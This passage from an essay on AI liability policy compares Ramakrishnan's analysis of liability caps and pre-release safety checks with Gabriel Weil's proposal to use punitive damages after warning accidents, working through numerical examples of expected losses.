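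Another of Ramakrishnan's examples is more favorable to caps, because safety is cheap enough that even a small fear of losing customers makes up for a low cap. A developer can pay $50 million for a safety program that leaves a 0.5 percent risk of a $200 billion disaster, or $200 million for one that leaves a 0.1 percent risk. With a cap of $20 billion and no loss of customers, the better program reduces the owners' expected loss by $80 million but costs an extra $150 million, so they refuse it. They would buy it if the disaster would cost them more than $37.5 billion in total. A company with Anthropic's franchise would reach that figure if it lost only about 1.3 percent of its franchise value.

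Ramakrishnan also cites research suggesting that companies fear reputational damage more than court-ordered payments. That research includes Karpoff and Lott's work on fraud, which is a poor guide to harm done to strangers.

Ramakrishnan describes a further problem, which applies to franchise value as well as to lawsuits. A developer that tests its models for dangers may find some, and the results could damage its reputation or help a plaintiff prove that it knew of the risk. A company with a valuable reputation may therefore prefer not to test. A cap would weaken the legal reason to avoid testing but not the commercial one. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is not enough and that government or independent experts must check developers' safety work beforehand.

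Gabriel Weil, another law professor, prefers strict liability. Weil argues that negligence law, which holds a company liable only if it failed to take reasonable precautions, fails when a model behaves in ways no known precaution could have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be negligent, just as it can be negligent to sell a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent.

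In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Weil proposes charging companies in advance for disasters that nobody could pay for. Courts would do this by awarding punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victims' losses, when a smaller accident shows that a company had risked a much larger one. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion releases a model with a 0.1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The disaster would leave $8.5 trillion unpaid, so the expected shortfall is $8.5 billion. If the same release has a 10 percent chance of causing a warning accident that does $1 billion of harm, a court could recover the expected shortfall by adding $85 billion to the damages for that accident.

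Anthropic could pay $86 billion, so Weil's approach works on companies that could pay for all but the largest disasters. But a court would have to estimate the chance of something that had never happened, and the punitive damages would be 85 times the victims' losses, when the Supreme Court has said they should rarely reach ten times.

A liability cap would greatly weaken Weil's plan, even for a developer that a real catastrophe would ruin. The developer would lose few customers over the warning accident, so damages would be almost its only loss. With a cap of $20 billion, it would pay less than a quarter of the $86 billion.
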